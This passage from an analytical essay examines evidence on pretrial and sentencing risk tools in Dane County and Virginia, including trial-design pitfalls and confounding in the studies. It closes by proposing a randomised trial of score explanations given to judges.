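Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because judges decided every case. The researchers know what the tool recommended, but not always what would have happened if the court had followed the recommendation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a judge working without the tool disagrees with its recommendation 30 times. In 22 of these, the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the defendant. Five of the 22 reoffend, so the tool would have avoided five mistakes but made 17 new ones, a net increase of 12. In the other eight, the tool recommends release and the judge sets cash bail. Here the tool makes eight more mistakes than the judge if all eight defendants would have reoffended, and eight fewer if none would have. Overall, the tool alone would therefore make between 4 and 20 more mistakes than the judge.

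Data from the other arm of the trial can narrow the range. Suppose that when judges see the tool, they release more of the people it recommends releasing, and three more people per 100 cases are released and stay out of trouble. Because assignment is random, at least three of the eight unknown defendants would have stayed out of trouble too. At most five would have reoffended, so the tool makes at most 14 more mistakes than the judge.

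| Comparison | What the trial can estimate |
|---|---|
| Judge with the tool and judge alone | The difference itself |
| Tool alone and judge alone | A range for the difference |
| Tool alone and judge with the tool | A range for the difference |
| Total mistakes by the judge or the tool | A range |

In Dane County, following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool alone is less accurate, but for the whole sample their results favour the judge only if unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and no ratio they tried favoured the PSA. They also gave the language model Llama 3 the same facts the PSA uses, and it too was harsher than the judge.

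A trial of explanations avoids most of this difficulty. Judges make the decisions in both arms, so the researcher can estimate the difference directly.

### When the trial changes the judge

In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in half the cases. This mix of cases with and without the tool could understate the effect of a tool that judges see every time.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* turns this concern into a formal model. When a judge disagrees with the tool, she follows it with probability *b* + *as*, where *s* is the share of her earlier cases that carried a score, *b* is her basic willingness to follow the tool, and *a* is how much seeing a score in every case adds to that willingness. If the tool's detention rate is higher than her own by *g*, using the tool in every case raises her rate by (*b* + *a*)*g*.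 A trial that shows the score in half her cases measures only (*b* + *a*/2)*g*, missing *ag*/2 of the effect.

In another version of the model, judges become less willing to follow the tool as they see more high-risk scores, perhaps because the jail is full. Suppose half the scores are high, and the probability of following the tool is 0.6 minus 0.4 times the share of all cases in which the judge saw a high score. That probability is 0.4 in regular use, where judges see a score in every case, and 0.5 in the trial, where they see one in half the cases. If the gap *g* is 25 percentage points, the trial measures an effect of 12.5 points, but regular use would produce only 10. In a further version, judges lose trust when they see the tool make mistakes. This version applies only where judges learn the outcomes in time, which is uncommon in court.

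The trial's original analysis found no statistically significant spillover between cases. But its test in effect shuffled the order in which cases with and without scores arrived. The judge's overall exposure stays at one half whatever the order, so the test could not detect an effect of exposure itself. This objection is sound, although it does not show that such an effect existed. In the paper's simulations of other ways to assign the same cases, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Those results follow from the behaviour the model assumes.

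Instructions can distort a trial more directly than exposure can. A judge told Yacoby and colleagues about being asked to follow the PSA during a pilot programme in another state because "they've been trying to assess how effective those are". The judge complied even when a recommendation seemed "a lot to ask someone to do".

Asking judges to follow a tool's recommendations makes an estimate of their reliance on it meaningless. For example, a judge might at first disagree with the tool in 30 of 100 cases and, without the request, adopt its advice in six of them. Her reliance would be 6/30, or 0.2. If she adopts it in 24 because the evaluators asked her to, her measured reliance is 0.8, and most of that is obedience to the evaluators. In a trial of explanations, a judge who thinks she must follow the recommendation cannot act on an error that the explanation reveals, so the trial would find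 no effect even if explanations help judges who feel free to disagree.

### What Virginia's records show

Researchers can sometimes use court records to estimate a tool's effects without running a trial. In Virginia, a court officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the form given to the judge if a defendant scores below the tool's cutoff. Defendants just below the cutoff are much like those just above it, except for the tick, so Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences on either side, a method known as regression discontinuity. The method would fail if officers adjusted scores to get the result they wanted, but they found no sudden change at the cutoff in defendants' age, race, sex or criminal record.

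The 2019 version of the paper reports that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The tool therefore influenced sentences, but when it advised against jail or prison, courts followed that advice in only 44 per cent of cases.

To estimate how the tool changed sentencing overall, which a comparison at the cutoff cannot show, Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences. They measured how sentences changed among eligible defendants when Virginia introduced the tool in 2002, then subtracted the change among defendants whose offences or records made them ineligible. If the custody rate fell by two percentage points in both groups, for example, the estimated effect would be zero.

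The net effect on custody and sentence length was close to zero, with little uncertainty. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. The researchers estimated that sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had designed the tool only to keep people out of jail, but judges seem to have read an empty box as a bad sign. An explanation of what an empty box meant might have corrected this, which is a more modest aim than helping judges spot a mistaken score.

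Reoffending did not fall either. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac estimated a rise of about one percentage point but did not treat it as robust. Their published 2024 article also reports no detectable gains in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

One reason was that judges often set aside the tool's advice for defendants under 23. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. With the tool in use, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones, and their sentences grew by about 12 per cent. If judges had complied fully, the relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 per cent. According to the 2024 article, full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi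 add that it would have slightly increased reoffending.

Judges may treat youth as a reason for leniency, so these departures are not necessarily errors. A feature attribution that showed how many points came from age might make such departures more common. That would then lower compliance, and perhaps accuracy, while bringing sentences closer to what judges consider just.

Sentences for rape in Virginia fell by about 24 per cent after the state introduced its separate tool for sex offences, even though the tool's recommendations could only lengthen the range of sentences. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gives them a second opinion to point to if a lenient sentence attracts criticism. An explanation of the score might make such sentences even easier to defend, whether or not it helps judges understand the risk.

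Some of the tool's influence probably came through plea bargaining, because most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas and the risk assessment is available during negotiations.

### A more favourable study of the same state

Tulane University's undated press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The AI tool's recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid jail or prison for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Defendants with such a recommendation spent nearly a month less in jail on average. The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, concludes that following the recommendations reduces incarceration and reoffending.

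The finding on incarceration concerns people whom the tool recommended for an alternative sentence. It is compatible with the results of Stevenson and Doleac, who also found more leniency for these defendants. But more custody in one group can offset less custody in another. For example, if the tool lowers the custody rate by six percentage points among 40 defendants with a recommendation and raises it by four points among 60 without one, the total number in custody stays the same, because each change amounts to 2.4 people.

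The claim about reoffending is much weaker. Tulane University reports that about 14 per cent of low-risk offenders reoffended when judges followed the recommendation, compared with 25.71 per cent when judges jailed them despite it. Judges did not choose between these sentences at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a hypothetical group of 100 low-risk defendants, 60 have stable homes and reoffend at a rate of 14 per cent, while 40 have nowhere to live and reoffend at 26 per cent, and the sentence affects neither rate. If judges jail only those 40, the records will show almost exactly the published gap, even though jail made no difference.

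The release does not say how the study dealt with this. Stevenson and Doleac found the opposite effect when they used the cutoff to compare similar defendants, with incarceration reducing reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Part of that reduction occurred because people in prison cannot commit crimes outside. The finding is evidence against the idea that jailing these defendants made them reoffend more, though it does not mean that jail is worth its cost.

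In the Tulane study, Black offenders with a recommendation got fewer alternative sentences than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac instead tested whether introducing the tool had widened the racial gap. They found no evidence of this statewide, though they could not rule out a 12 per cent increase in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. The gap did grow in the courts where the tool appeared to influence judges most.

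### The overall verdict on the tools

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most, based partly on evidence from Dane County and Virginia. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the meta-analysis adds little to the better studies.

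The review also finds no sign that judges rely too much on the tools. This finding is less certain, because judges who often override a tool may still follow the rest of its advice without checking it.

Judges may also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. The review describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the tool's recommendations. These judges were less likely than others to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the tool were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though such an address hardly predicts misconduct. An explanation might help the judges who did worse than the tool and distract those who did better, with little change on average.

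These studies all test a risk tool or its recommendation, and none holds the recommendation fixed while varying the explanation. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, comes closest to isolating one part of what judges see. She compared bail decisions for defendants who had identical risk scores but different recommendations. Lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with the same score received lenient bail. She argues that a recommendation can give judges information and also change their incentives. This is a reason for a trial of explanations to give every judge the same recommendation in the same words.

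### How to run a trial of the explanation

Such a trial could take place in a state that already uses a sentencing tool and whose records show that judges look at its output. Every judge would continue to receive the score and recommendation. A random half would also receive an explanation in every eligible case, which avoids the problem of judges seeing explanations in only some of their cases. The other half would start receiving explanations a year later, so no court would go without them permanently.

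Adjusting for each judge's custody rate in the year before the trial would greatly reduce the number of judges needed. If *r* is the correlation between judges' custody rates in one year and the next, the adjustment multiplies that number by about 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, the 84 judges per arm in the earlier calculation become 43, so a state with as many judges as Virginia could run the trial. The researcher should leave out cases where a plea deal fixes the sentence. She should also keep the explanation from prosecutors until plea negotiations are over, or the trial will partly measure the explanation's effect on bargaining.

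She would fix the outcomes in a public plan before the trial starts.

| Outcome | Measurement | Earliest result |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How often judges open the explanation before deciding | A few weeks |
| Response to errors | How often judges follow recommendations that rest on a wrong input | About a year |
| Sentences | Custody rate and length, separately for each recommendation and racial group | About a year |
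| Mistaken releases and detentions | The change in each, by the method used in Dane County | At least four years |

The best main outcome is how judges respond to errors, because everyone can agree that they should not follow a recommendation based on a conviction the defendant does not have. The researcher cannot plant errors in real cases, but trained clerks can find existing ones by recalculating the scores from court records. If one file in twenty contains an error that changes the recommendation, 86 judges with 200 cases each would see about 860 such files. With a within-judge correlation of 0.2, that is enough to detect a fall from 60 to about 44 per cent in how often judges follow the flawed advice, but not a much smaller fall. The researcher should also check how often judges follow sound advice.

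In both arms of the study, clerks who find an error in a file have to report it at once to the judge and the defence lawyer. If they checked files before sentencing, errors would be corrected before the study could measure how judges respond to them. Clerks should therefore check each file immediately after sentencing, while the sentence can still be corrected. Some defendants may spend a few days in custody because of an error that an earlier check would have caught, so an ethics board has to decide whether this delay is acceptable. If it is not, the researcher should test judges' responses to errors only in simulated cases.

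Judges must remain free to reject the recommendation. Virginia law also requires this, because the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* reserves sentencing decisions for the judicial officer or other person responsible for making them. The researcher should state this freedom in writing, not tell judges which result she hopes for, and ask them afterwards whether anyone encouraged them to follow the tool. The court's management should not see results for individual judges.

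Defendants cannot easily refuse to take part when their judge is in the trial, so they need other protection. Lawyers in both arms should be able to see and challenge the facts that went into the score. Where the law entitles a defendant to an explanation, as Article 86 of the EU AI Act does, the trial cannot withhold it and could only randomise whether the judge sees one automatically. An independent committee should review the results during the year and be able to stop the trial, for example if the explanation clearly increases custody for people the tool recommends for probation.

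The court should also agree not to change the tool or the wording of the explanation during that year. If it has to change either, the researcher should analyse cases from before and after the change separately.
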